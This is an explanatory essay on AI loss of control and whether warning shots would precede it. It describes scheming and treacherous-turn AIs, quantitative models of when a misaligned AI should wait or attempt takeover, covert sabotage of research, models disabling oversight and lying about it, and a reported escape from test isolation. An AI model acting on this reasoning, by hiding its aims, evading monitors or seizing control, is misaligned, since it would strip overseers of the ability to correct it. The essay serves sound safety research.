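# Permanent loss of control over AI without a warning shot

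## What does it mean to lose control of AI for good without a warning shot?

Some researchers worry that people could permanently lose control of an advanced AI system without any earlier incident having prompted them to prevent it. A warning shot is an event short of irreversible catastrophe that gives people reason to believe a larger AI danger is real. The newsletter post *Warning shots* (2026) notes with some dismay that many people assume governments will do little about AI until one occurs. They expect a system to misbehave badly enough to frighten everyone but cause only survivable damage, so that companies and governments act while they still can. In the worst case, this never happens or happens too late to help.

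### The systems and how they go wrong

The worry is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, working as agents. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A chatbot's user can decide whether to follow its advice, but an agent may run a bad command before the user can review it.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can arise by accident, because developers can't fully predict what behaviour their training will produce. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by over 100 experts, describes two ways this happens. First, the training signal can be a poor stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing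 those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Second, a model can learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

A system's capabilities (what it can do) are distinct from its propensities (what it is disposed to do). A model might be able to switch off the software that monitors it but never do so, and a model with a strong tendency to cheat might be too clumsy to get away with it. Evaluations can test either property, but they don't always distinguish between the two. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it when confronted. This is decent evidence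 that the models could do it, but weaker evidence about what they would do unprompted, since the instruction came fairly close to asking for it.

An AI system's ability to escape human control also depends on what it has access to. A model deployed as a customer service chatbot has few ways to copy itself, but the same model has several if it has permission to create cloud servers. To escape and remain outside human control, a system would need to hide its behaviour from monitors, carry out long plans in messy real environments, and keep running while people tried to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems fell well short of being able to do all of this, but that was before the incidents of the following summer.

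### Degrees of lost control

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside effective human control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. This definition closely follows Bengio and colleagues, who describe recovery as "either extremely costly or impossible". They distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for so many important decisions, without any system working against them. An escape is an active loss of control, but it would presumably be harder to notice and reverse in a society that had already handed over most of its decisions to AI.

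Other definitions are much looser. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared several in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after a user had told it to change nothing. The international definition would exclude this case because control was simple to regain.

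Stix and colleagues propose three grades of loss of control. Deviation covers events that cause some harm and are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at enormous cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, which in practice means human extinction.

A review of 130 works yielded 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to price. It plotted those 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), using economic cost as a proxy for both. Each score is 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so $550 trillion scores 100. The line between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. Eight scenarios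 fell in Bounded and four, all involving extinction, fell in Strict.

This is useful for stopping people from calling every rogue purchase a loss of control, but it works badly for permanence. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph can't represent a loss of control that is permanent but low-cost. They acknowledge that severity and persistence needn't be equal in every case. They also put human disempowerment out of scope because it is so uncertain.

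Humanity could permanently lose control of AI without anyone dying. Suppose AI systems ran the power grids, factories and weapons, kept people fed, and could not be overruled. The economy might even be booming. Bengio and colleagues allow for something like this when they list the "marginalisation" of humanity alongside its extinction as an outcome that some experts take seriously.

The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer regain control, whether or not any harm is yet visible. In a rogue deployment, for example, copies of an AI run without authorisation and outside the developer's oversight. The copies might spread too widely for anyone to remove them all while still causing no harm, and harm might follow years later or never. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because people may struggle to say when control was lost.

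### What counts as a warning shot

In the broad sense, a "warning shot" is any AI-caused event that raises concern. In a narrower sense, it is a harmful act by an AI that fails or does only limited damage, such as an attempted data centre takeover that staff stop in time. Some definitions require much greater harm. AISafety.info's explainer *What is a "warning shot"?*, which traces the term to a 2019 article by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a narrow usage that requires disastrous consequences like mass death. EA Forum's *Warning shot* requires a global catastrophe, and uses "warning sign" for lesser events and even for persuasive books.

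AISafety.info adds that a warning shot must stop short of human extinction, which would leave nobody to warn. The cut-off should be earlier, at the point of no return, because a disaster after that could leave billions of people warned but unable to do anything about it.

Another approach defines a warning shot by its effect on observers. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, counted an event as a warning shot only if it changed the minds of more than half of the relevant people who were then sceptical of existential risk from AI. Christiano replied that this was a high bar, and that COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about pandemics.

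Gwern Branwen's essay *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* raises an objection to definitions of this kind, calling a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a disaster, so one observer can see a near miss where another sees a minor bug, already patched. People who say they'll take the risk seriously after a warning shot are therefore making a circular promise, because they will only call an event a warning shot if it convinces them.

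Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, treated the threats as something to patch, and the public set them to music. Early attempts at harm come from systems too weak to succeed, so they look silly, like a small child's death threats. Even real deaths might not settle the matter. *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* describes a hypothetical case in which AI causes the deaths of intensive-care patients. The industry may suppress the cause, the public may disbelieve it, and some people may start arguing about whether doctors should have kept the patients alive.

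Gwern's objection seems right against any definition that counts an event as a warning shot only if it changes people's minds. It has less force against a definition that separates the event from the reaction, because an event can give people reason to believe in a danger whether or not they end up believing in it. An event E is evidence for a danger D when P(E | D) is greater than P(E | not D), and the ratio between them measures how strong the evidence is. If a model copied itself to an outside server and falsified the logs, the ratio would be large, even if every newspaper ignored the story. For a chatbot that makes threats it has no means of carrying out, the ratio is much more open to dispute.

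People will keep disputing ratios, so much of Gwern's point still holds as a prediction about how they behave. The point also shows the need for a second term to describe what people are hoping for. A heeded warning is a warning shot that leads to effective action before the point of no return. Nobody can be sure that one has occurred until well afterwards.

### Where the idea comes from

The fear of machines taking control is about as old as computing. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing's remark from 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage. The mathematician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime codebreaking colleague, described how this could happen. A machine able to design a better machine could set off an "intelligence explosion". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming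 that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But his famous line about the last invention people need ever make carried a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* notes that quotations often omit the condition. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave a reason why control might be lost without warning. In what he called the treacherous turn, a misaligned AI cooperates while it is weak and acts on its own aims once it expects to succeed. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no sign of approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board, would ever produce common knowledge that the time to act had come, because the evidence would always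 be open to dispute. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* points out that a fire alarm in this sense concerns how capable AI has become, whereas a warning shot usually involves misbehaviour. Its example of a possible alarm was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Leading systems have since reached that standard, and experts still disagree about what lies ahead. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got past their isolation from the internet during a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, reported that OpenAI described the event as a "warning shot" to itself and the world.

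### How a warning can go missing

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay that favours halting the race to superintelligence, counts a warning as successful only if it leads to effective action. The event has to happen early enough, and people have to notice it and blame AI for it. They then have to respond by restraining AI development, even though buying more AI for defence may be easier. The last condition assumes a particular policy, which readers need not accept. Even without that assumption, there may be no effective warning because nothing happens, because nobody notices what happens, or because people notice and don't act in time.

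No single body of evidence bears on all of these. Inaction is the easiest to study, since it leaves a public record. The relevant evidence includes past disasters, what companies and governments did after earlier AI incidents, and how much time they had. Inaction can also happen on a small scale. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious agent activity to OpenAI on June 27, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

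To judge how often events go unseen, we need evidence about detection, such as how much of agents' activity anyone checks and how often monitors catch misbehaviour that testers have planted. Incidents discovered months late also help, because they suggest that others haven't been discovered at all.

Disaster wouldn't be guaranteed even without any warnings, because people sometimes act on an argument alone. *Warning shots* gives the example of nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments seem to have understood before anyone detonated one.

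The case where no AI visibly misbehaves is the hardest to test, because a misaligned AI that behaves well until it can win would produce the same clean record as an aligned one. If the two would behave identically until then, the record can't favour either hypothesis, however long it gets. Evidence would have to come from the internal workings of models, tests that offer a model what looks like a real chance to escape, or arguments about whether a misaligned system would have the patience and skill to wait.

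## Would a misaligned AI show itself before it could win?

A misaligned AI that understood its position would have good reason to behave well until it could win. But if it expected its developers to retrain or replace it first, it might do better to try to take control early, even at poor odds, which would probably give people a warning. Nobody can yet measure which pressure will be stronger in future systems, but researchers can work out what each outcome would require.

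### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which AI gradually takes over driving, factory work and some military jobs. Occasionally a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AI's bad judgement, so engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from the data that smarter AI is safer. Then a research team builds a machine with general intelligence and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't do any damage. The smarter it gets, the better it cooperates. By now anyone who is still worried has a long record of false alarms, and the team lets the AI out, after which it turns on them.

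The people in this story don't distinguish harm caused by incompetence from harm caused by misaligned aims. Accidents caused by incompetence become rarer as AI gets smarter. But a misaligned AI becomes more dangerous as it gets smarter, because it gets better at pursuing its own aims. In Bostrom's words, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". A falling accident rate is therefore good evidence that AI is becoming more competent, but it reveals hardly anything about the AI's aims.

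An AI can make a treacherous turn without having planned it in advance. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do this by being helpful and charming and by making money. Later it works out that it could achieve the goal more fully by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines deception as a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what it outputs. By that definition, the AI isn't deceiving anyone until it thinks of the electrodes, so even a perfect lie detector would find nothing before then.

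Bostrom also describes an AI that doesn't mind being shut down, because it expects its developers to give its replacement much the same goals. It might even malfunction on purpose, in an interesting or reassuring way, so that engineers who examine the failure think they have learned something and trust their next design more. People could mistake such an incident for a warning shot even though it increased the danger.

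### What the AI would have to be like

To hide its intentions until it could win, an AI would need lasting aims, knowledge of its own situation, and the ability to plan. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined these premises at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

Training rewards a model for what happens within a limited period, which Carlsmith calls an episode. An AI that cares only about the current episode gains nothing by hiding its aims until after the episode ends. But an AI may learn aims that extend beyond the episode. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes, it might learn to want coins only during those ten minutes or for all time. Both aims can earn the same reward, so training doesn't directly favor either one. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which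 never selected people for caring about the next trillion years, though some do. Developers might also give an AI long-term aims deliberately, for example by rewarding decisions that look good for a company's long-run profits.

How much an AI gains by seizing control depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns the same reward at every step for as long as it runs. It can stay under human control and risk being shut down, or accept a one-off penalty to seize control and run for ever. With a 1% chance of shutdown per step and a discount factor of 0.99 (a reward at the next step is worth 99% of the same reward now), staying under control is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 steps' reward. Seizing control is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99), or 99 steps' reward, minus the penalty.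 The AI therefore gains by seizing control if the penalty is less than about 49 steps' reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 9.2 steps' reward and seizing control is worth 9.0 before the penalty, so a short-sighted AI would comply even if there were no penalty.

The AI must also know that it is an AI, that people are testing it, and that they would probably retrain it if they knew its goals. Researchers call this situational awareness. Carlsmith expects AIs to develop it unless developers try to prevent it, and he thinks developers should try for AIs that do some kinds of work.

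Carlsmith has greater doubts about planning. A neural network's goals, habits and skills may be tangled together, rather than split into a set of goals and a separate reasoning engine that serves any goal equally well. He gives the example of an animal-rights activist who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for charity. However hard the activist tries, he will probably do the job worse than someone who enjoys it, because his compassion gets in the way. A scheming AI might have a similar handicap, which could show in its work. On the other hand, spies do hold down jobs in governments they despise. Carlsmith lists confusion about goal-directedness among his top candidates for how thinking about AI alignment as a whole might be misguided.

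He put the chance of scheming at about 25%, given ordinary training methods and a goal-directed model sophisticated enough to scheme. That is one person's judgement from 2023, but it seems about right to treat a patient, hidden AI as a serious possibility, though nobody has shown that it is the normal case.

### Too weak to scare anyone or too strong to fail

Even an impatient AI might give little warning if it went from harmless to unbeatable too quickly. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, Kokotajlo claimed that only a "very narrow range" of capability separates an AI too stupid to do frightening damage from one too smart to fail at a takeover. He thought an AI inside that range would probably realise it was there and wait. The most plausible exception he could think of was an AI with little to gain from waiting, which might gamble on an escape with a 1% chance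 of success. He put the probability of something like this happening at about 5%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say harm doesn't grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human didn't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. They think any AI that fails visibly will be much weaker than the one to worry about, so people may not draw the right lesson from its failure.

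Christiano replied to Kokotajlo by asking whether the claim holds for humans. Hardly anyone can take over a country, but many people can kill others or do something that terrifies everyone who hears about it. He expected AI employees to embezzle funds, AI assistants to threaten their users and AI soldiers to desert long before any AI could seize power. He put only a 10–20% probability on a world where every misaligned AI wants to take over, so that the only frightening event would be a failed takeover.

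Much of this disagreement came from Kokotajlo's demanding definition of a warning shot, as he soon acknowledged. He granted that a series of smaller incidents might persuade most sceptics, and that this was much more likely than a single decisive event. Under a less demanding definition, a fairly wide range of AIs seem able to cause a warning shot. But in Christiano's own forecast, the warnings could stop as developers gradually fixed the crude failures, because an assistant that steals isn't useful. The remaining failures would be those in which an AI waits for a chance to betray people. The earlier failures would then serve as a warning only to the extent that people generalised from them.

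Kokotajlo later put the argument better in a discussion of Evan Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. Suppose AIs improve smoothly at taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether they could currently win, but the last two abilities mature first. Then no AI will make an attempt until it is likely to succeed, and the first attempt anyone sees will work. This doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. Kokotajlo compared it to a mutiny, where the crew keep quiet until enough of them are ready.

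The argument that there would be no warning is weakest where it assumes that an AI will learn to judge its chances of winning before it tries to take over. An AI gets a lot of practice at working out what people want to hear, but almost none at judging whether it could defeat them all, because it can't rehearse a takeover without giving itself away. This is some reason to expect the second skill to develop more slowly, though a cautious AI could allow for its own ignorance.

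Another participant in that discussion thought warnings were likely. Their rough odds, which assumed steady progress and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AI systems could do each level of harm, were 95% for minor damage, 90% for acts comparable to crimes, such as running a Ponzi scheme, 60% for something terrible enough to be huge news, and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world. Someone can therefore be confident of early warnings in general and still think that a failed takeover, the most persuasive warning, will probably never happen.

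### When waiting pays

Whether an AI should wait is a question about expected value. Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to it, a failed one 0, and never trying c. Let p be the chance that an attempt now would succeed and p′ the chance that a later one would. Let s be the chance that the AI survives until then with its aims unaltered. It should act now only if

p > c and p > s·p′.

Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of success if it acts now and an 80% chance if it acts later. Success is worth 1 to it, failure 0, and never trying 0.01. If it has a 50% chance of surviving unaltered until later, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, twenty times the 0.02 it gets from acting now, so it waits. If that chance is only 1%, waiting is worth 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, so it acts now despite a 98% chance of failure. The two options are equal when its chance of surviving unaltered, s, equals its chance of success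 now divided by its chance later, p/p′, which here is 2.5%.

Saklakov's model can't produce this kind of patience because every takeover in it succeeds. An AI that is certain to win has no reason to delay, so in the model it acts at once or never. But the model does show that c could be large. In the far-sighted example, a compliant AI expects about 50 steps' reward, compared with 99 from a takeover that involves no loss. If failure meant getting nothing, the AI would need better than even odds to make an attempt worthwhile, so it wouldn't gamble at 2%.

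Frequent retraining has the opposite effect because it lowers s. *Can the AI afford to wait*, an EA Forum post, describes how an AI with a peculiar goal might lose its chance. Training might change the goal as a side effect, or developers might fix it deliberately. They might also drop the model because a rival has overtaken it or the board has fired the chief executive. Replacing one unintelligible goal with another would matter little to people, but it would be a catastrophe for an AI that held the first. If each new version has an even chance of keeping the old aims, s is about 3.1% after five versions, and the AI in the example would still wait. After six versions, s is about 1.6%, and the AI should act now.

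According to the same post, whether an AI should wait depends on how fast its odds of success rise compared with its rate of "goal decay", the risk that it loses its aims over time. If its chance of success doubled every six months, for instance, it should wait as long as its monthly risk of losing its aims was below about 11%. Faster progress therefore makes waiting more attractive, because fewer replacements separate a weak AI from a strong one. Early, clumsy attempts are most likely when developers change their models often and abilities grow slowly.

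One theory is that once a model performs well purely for strategic reasons, its underlying goal no longer affects its score, so training doesn't push the goal to change. The post counters that training would then do nothing to preserve the goal either. An AI might protect its goal by manipulating its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking, but that looks very difficult. If an AI becomes able to attempt a takeover before it learns to do this, the first attempt may come from a system under pressure to act before training changes its goal.

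A commenter on the post doubted that AI systems would have fixed goals to defend, and so expected neither premature rebellion nor much fanaticism. This seems right but incomplete. Attachment to its current aims would lead an AI to scheme as well as to rush, so someone who doubts that attachment should expect fewer patient plots as well as fewer desperate attempts.

An AI's expectations about its successors also matter. The rule above counts any change of aims as a total loss, but a replacement might share the old aims. Suppose the replacement has a 10% chance of sharing them in the case where s was 1%. The chance that some AI with those aims is around later then rises from 1% to about 11%, and waiting is worth about 0.09, which again beats acting at 0.02. Bostrom's AI that is indifferent to its own demise is the extreme case.

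Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, includes a story about an AI that wants to seize power but never tries. In March 2028, a misaligned model called CoCo-Q has automated software engineering at a leading AI company. It knows that it is too weak to take over. It finds several security holes in its data centre but leaves them alone because exploiting them isn't worth the risk of getting caught. Occasionally, it quietly sabotages research that could expose it. There has been no major incident, so company leaders and governments see no need to slow down. In December, the company deploys CoCo-R, a misaligned successor that can automate all of AI research, which eventually leads to a takeover.

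By the wait-or-act rule, it is odd for CoCo-Q to hold back if it expects to lose everything when CoCo-R arrives, unless its p is practically zero, its c is above its odds, or it hopes its successor will share its aims. The post gives two reasons to doubt the last of these. An AI that cares about itself gains nothing from a successor that is selfish in the same way, and two misaligned models could easily end up with different goals. Developers could make different goals more likely by changing major elements of the training between generations. The post also suggests raising the value of not trying, by paying early schemers to reveal their misalignment and help make later models safe instead of attacking.

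Another commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* noted that an AI has options besides waiting and attempting a takeover. An AI with unusual aims could trade, bargain or openly ask for what it wants, as people with unusual aims generally do. These options all raise c, the value of never trying, and a modest rise is enough to deter an attempt that is unlikely to succeed. If c were 0.05 in the worked example, the AI wouldn't attempt a takeover with a 2% chance of success, however short its future.

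*bmc's shortform*, a short LessWrong post, suggests provoking early takeover attempts by limiting how much smarter each new system is than the last and making sure that successive systems are misaligned with each other as well as with people. An AI that was about to be replaced would then have an incentive to try something even at low odds, and its failure would serve as a final warning. The incentive makes sense, but the plan is risky. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, there is about an even chance that at least one of 35 independent attempts works, so the plan depends on people stopping after the first few.

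People's fear of AI can also shorten the AI's horizon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma in which people worry that AI will gain the upper hand while the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Both may then have an incentive to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. In the rule, every credible threat of shutdown lowers s. Human caution may therefore lead the AI to make its attempt earlier, when it is more likely to fail, which is still worrying but better than a later success.

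### The most overconfident AI moves first

The argument so far has concerned a single AI that knows its odds of winning. If there are many AIs and each has to guess its odds, the typical AI no longer determines when the first attack comes. The pseudonymous blogger titotal made this argument in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a video-game player who charges in while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed.

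titotal imagined 1,000 misaligned AIs, all secretly preparing to take over. Each one estimates how many years of preparation it needs for, say, an 80% chance of victory, and attacks when that time is up. The right answer is 10 years. The estimates are correct on average, but they vary with a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two-thirds of the AIs guess between 8 and 12. When titotal ran the simulation many times, the first attack most often came at about 3.8 years, and it never came close to year 10.

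The result follows from order statistics, the branch of probability that deals with the smallest or largest of a set of random draws. If F(t) is the chance that one AI's estimate is below t, then the chance that all n independent AIs are still waiting at time t is (1 − F(t))ⁿ. With n = 1,000 this collapses early, because it takes only one very low guess to end the wait. On average, the most extreme of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies 3.24 standard deviations from the mean. The expected time of the first attack is therefore

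10 − 2 × 3.24 ≈ 3.5 years.

This average is a little earlier than titotal's 3.8 years because 3.8 is the most common result, while the average includes a tail of even earlier attacks. With 10 AIs, the earliest draw is on average 1.54 standard deviations before the mean, which puts the first attack at about 6.9 years. With 3 AIs, it is 0.85 standard deviations before the mean, and the first attack comes at about 8.3 years. So even among three independent schemers, the first would on average attack almost two years too soon. The chance that none of the three is premature is (1/2)³, or one in eight. For 10 AIs it is about one in a thousand, and for 1,000 it is practically zero.

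titotal also tried releasing the AIs one after another over five years, with later models needing less preparation and making smaller errors. The preparation needed fell from 10 years to 1, and the standard deviation from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came 1.7 years in and was 7.6 years premature. The weak, early models got a head start, and some of them badly overrated themselves.

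A clever AI that knows the first attacker is usually the most overconfident might add a safety margin to its own estimate, much as an experienced bidder at an auction bids below what an item seems to be worth. If all 1,000 AIs added 6.5 years, the first attack would come at year 10 on average. But the typical AI would then be planning to wait more than 16 years, however many times it was retrained, and rivals with other goals might take control first. Just a few AIs that didn't add the margin could also ruin the others' chances by attacking too early. titotal thinks some AIs might be extremely cautious but sees no reason why all of them would be.

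### A thousand near-copies

titotal's AIs make their mistakes independently, and the result depends heavily on that. Hubinger gives several reasons to doubt it. Training a frontier model costs far more than running it, so once a company has trained one it will run a great many copies. Most other organisations will buy or rent the same model, because that is cheaper than training their own. The few that do train their own will probably imitate whatever worked, since a failed training run is so expensive. And if developers use one generation of AI to build the next, the resemblance may persist over time.

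Hubinger argues that in such a world, all advanced AI systems will be about equally aligned or misaligned. A misaligned AI wouldn't need to guard against a different one attacking first, or a replacement having different goals. The whole group could wait for the best moment and act together. Hubinger therefore thinks that a warning shot from deceptive AI is unlikely, even if progress is gradual.

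It is possible to test how much this matters by giving titotal's 1,000 AIs a shared error. Write each AI's estimate as

T = 10 + 2 × (√0.9 × Z + √0.1 × e),

where Z is an error that all of them share and e is an error peculiar to each. Z and e are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate still has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, but any two estimates now have a correlation of 0.9. The shared error averages out to nothing over many runs, so only the individual errors bring the expected first attack forward:

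10 − 2 × √0.1 × 3.24 ≈ 8 years.

For no attack to be premature, the shared error must be cautious enough to outweigh the most overconfident individual error. This requires √0.9 × Z to be at least √0.1 × 3.24, or Z to be at least 1.08, which happens about 14% of the time. The most overconfident individual error varies a bit from run to run, but allowing for this hardly changes the answer. The same method gives the figures for other correlations.

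| Correlation between estimates | Expected first attack | Chance that no attack is premature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 years | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 5.4 years | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.0 years | 14% |
| 0.99 | 9.4 years | 37% |

With a correlation of 0.9, 1,000 near-copies give about as much early warning as three or four independent AIs. titotal's conclusion still holds in a weaker form, since at least one attack is premature 86% of the time. But an attack at year 8 is a much worse warning than one at year 3.5, because the attacker is most of the way to being ready. The typical AI also strikes sooner after the first one, about 2 years later on average, compared with 6.5 years when the errors are independent.

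Nobody knows what the real correlation would be, and 0.9 is only an illustration. Hubinger's critics in the discussion expected AI systems to share algorithms but not the data developers use to adapt them to particular jobs, and thought alignment might vary with that data. Hubinger answered that a model general enough to do every job needs only slight adjustment for a particular one, which wouldn't change what it fundamentally cares about. The critics also pointed out that humans are built very alike and still fail to cooperate. Even identical copies may be rivals if each cares about its own survival.

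Copies of one model would also have different evidence about how strong people's defences were, since one might be writing code inside an AI company while another answers letters for an insurance firm. This would make their estimates less correlated, though probably not uncorrelated, because they would all share any blind spot that came from training. The table suggests that a clean run is likely only if the correlation is very high. Even at a correlation of 1, when the AIs in effect make a single guess, that guess is too optimistic half the time.

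A lack of attacks would also be less reassuring if AIs were homogeneous. titotal argues that if most advanced AIs were malevolent, people would see a great many botched attempts, and that if few were, plenty of friendly AIs could help fight them. But if the near-copies Hubinger describes were misaligned, nearly all of them would be, and they might still make no attempts for a long time.

### What the simulation leaves out

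titotal reduces an AI's judgement to a single number, its estimate of the preparation it needs. Real systems have jagged abilities, meaning that they are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. This probably makes early failures more likely. A model that was superb at breaking into computers but naive about politics might overrate its chances, get some distance, and fail in front of everybody. But the first AI able to take over might be jagged too. *Can the AI afford to wait* suggests that it could be well below human level at many tasks, so an uneven set of skills is no guarantee that an attempt will fail.

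One reader of that post thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would be fairly rational, and that the reckless attempts would come from weaker systems. Another replied that a system could reason well about the world but badly about its own values and future versions, because training may never have tested it on those. The second view seems more plausible for current kinds of AI. It would mean that the wait-or-act rule is better at describing what an AI should do given its own values than at predicting what it will do.

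The simulated AIs can't cooperate. If they could, they might agree to wait and try to restrain any that refused, which would delay the first attack. titotal doubts that such a pact would hold. Even perfectly rational members couldn't be sure that the others were rational, a member might gain a lot by betraying the plot, and a conspiracy among thousands of AIs gives people more chances to discover it. Failed attacks could also set off a wave of others, as the remaining AIs attacked earlier than planned because they expected a crackdown to reduce their chances. Near-copies would have less trouble agreeing if they shared the same goals.

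titotal accepts that the argument fails if AI goes from harmless to world-destroying almost at once, though weaker systems might still make attempts before that leap began. A milder version of the problem appears in another of titotal's simulations, which spreads the releases over 50 years. The preparation needed falls from 100 years for the earliest models to 1 year for the last, and the standard deviation of their estimates falls from 10 years to 0.1. The first attack is not premature in this simulation, because even the overconfident early models expect to need decades, and the more accurate later models are ready to attack before then. When titotal cut the initial requirement to 70 years, the first attack was premature again. So premature attacks can be absent even without a sudden leap, if a takeover is very hard at first and abilities then improve quickly.

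An AI in the simulation is either hiding or openly at war, which leaves out actions in between, such as CoCo-Q's sabotage of the research that might expose it. Such sabotage could go on for months without anyone being sure it was happening, and it improves the odds for whichever AI eventually attempts a takeover. The simulation also leaves out smaller crimes. An AI that steals money for some limited purpose reveals itself without ever having considered a takeover, and Christiano's forecast depends mostly on cases like that.

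A failed attempt may also be too weak to alarm anyone. The AI that is worst at estimating its chances may well be bad at everything else a takeover requires, so the first attack could look like a silly malfunction. titotal concedes that a single laughable attack might give people a false sense of security, but expects them to recognize the danger if slightly stronger attacks followed. For that to happen, the AIs would have to misjudge their chances by different amounts and attack far enough apart for people to learn from each failure. If the AIs were 1,000 near-copies, most of the attempts might come at almost the same time.

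## Can dangerous capability grow without being noticed?

A patient AI would be less dangerous if people knew how capable it was, because they could restrict its access before it was able to take control, whatever its goals. Developers run evaluations to measure a model's capabilities, and these tests detect a good deal. But they can miss an ability if the testers don't draw out the model's best performance, if the ability emerges between two rounds of testing, if the model behaves differently in tests than in real work, or if nobody outside the company has seen the model.

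### What a test score can prove

In a typical capability evaluation, a team gives a model a set of tasks, such as finding the flaw in a piece of software, and counts how many it completes. The result depends on the wording of the instructions, the tools, the time allowed and the number of attempts, as well as on the model. Write q(s) for the success rate under set-up s, and q* for the best rate that any set-up could produce. Then

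q* ≥ q(s) for every s,

and a team can only try a few set-ups. Apart from luck, and cases where the model has already seen the answers, a measured rate is therefore a lower bound. A success shows that the ability exists, but a failure shows only that this team didn't get it out of the model this time.

Tests are most likely to miss an ability by chance when it rarely works. Suppose an agent can break out of a secure environment in 1% of its attempts. A company that runs the test 100 times has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no escapes. As a rule of thumb, n failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence, so 100 failures are compatible with a success rate of 3%. If the company then runs the agent 10,000 times in similar conditions, a 1% success rate means about 100 escapes.

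The bound applies only to the task tested. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in practice. They think the tests often overstate a model's ability, because real work is messier than a benchmark. This error can make AI look more dangerous than it is, but tests that exaggerate how well a model does office work can still miss a dangerous skill entirely.

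### Tests that draw out too little

Elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance out of it, is hard partly because the best methods keep changing. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains have increasingly come from refining models after their initial training and from letting them use more computing power on each answer. A model that failed a test in January may therefore pass it in June, with the same underlying network, because somebody has found a better way to use it. A developer that has already published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network) can't recall them.

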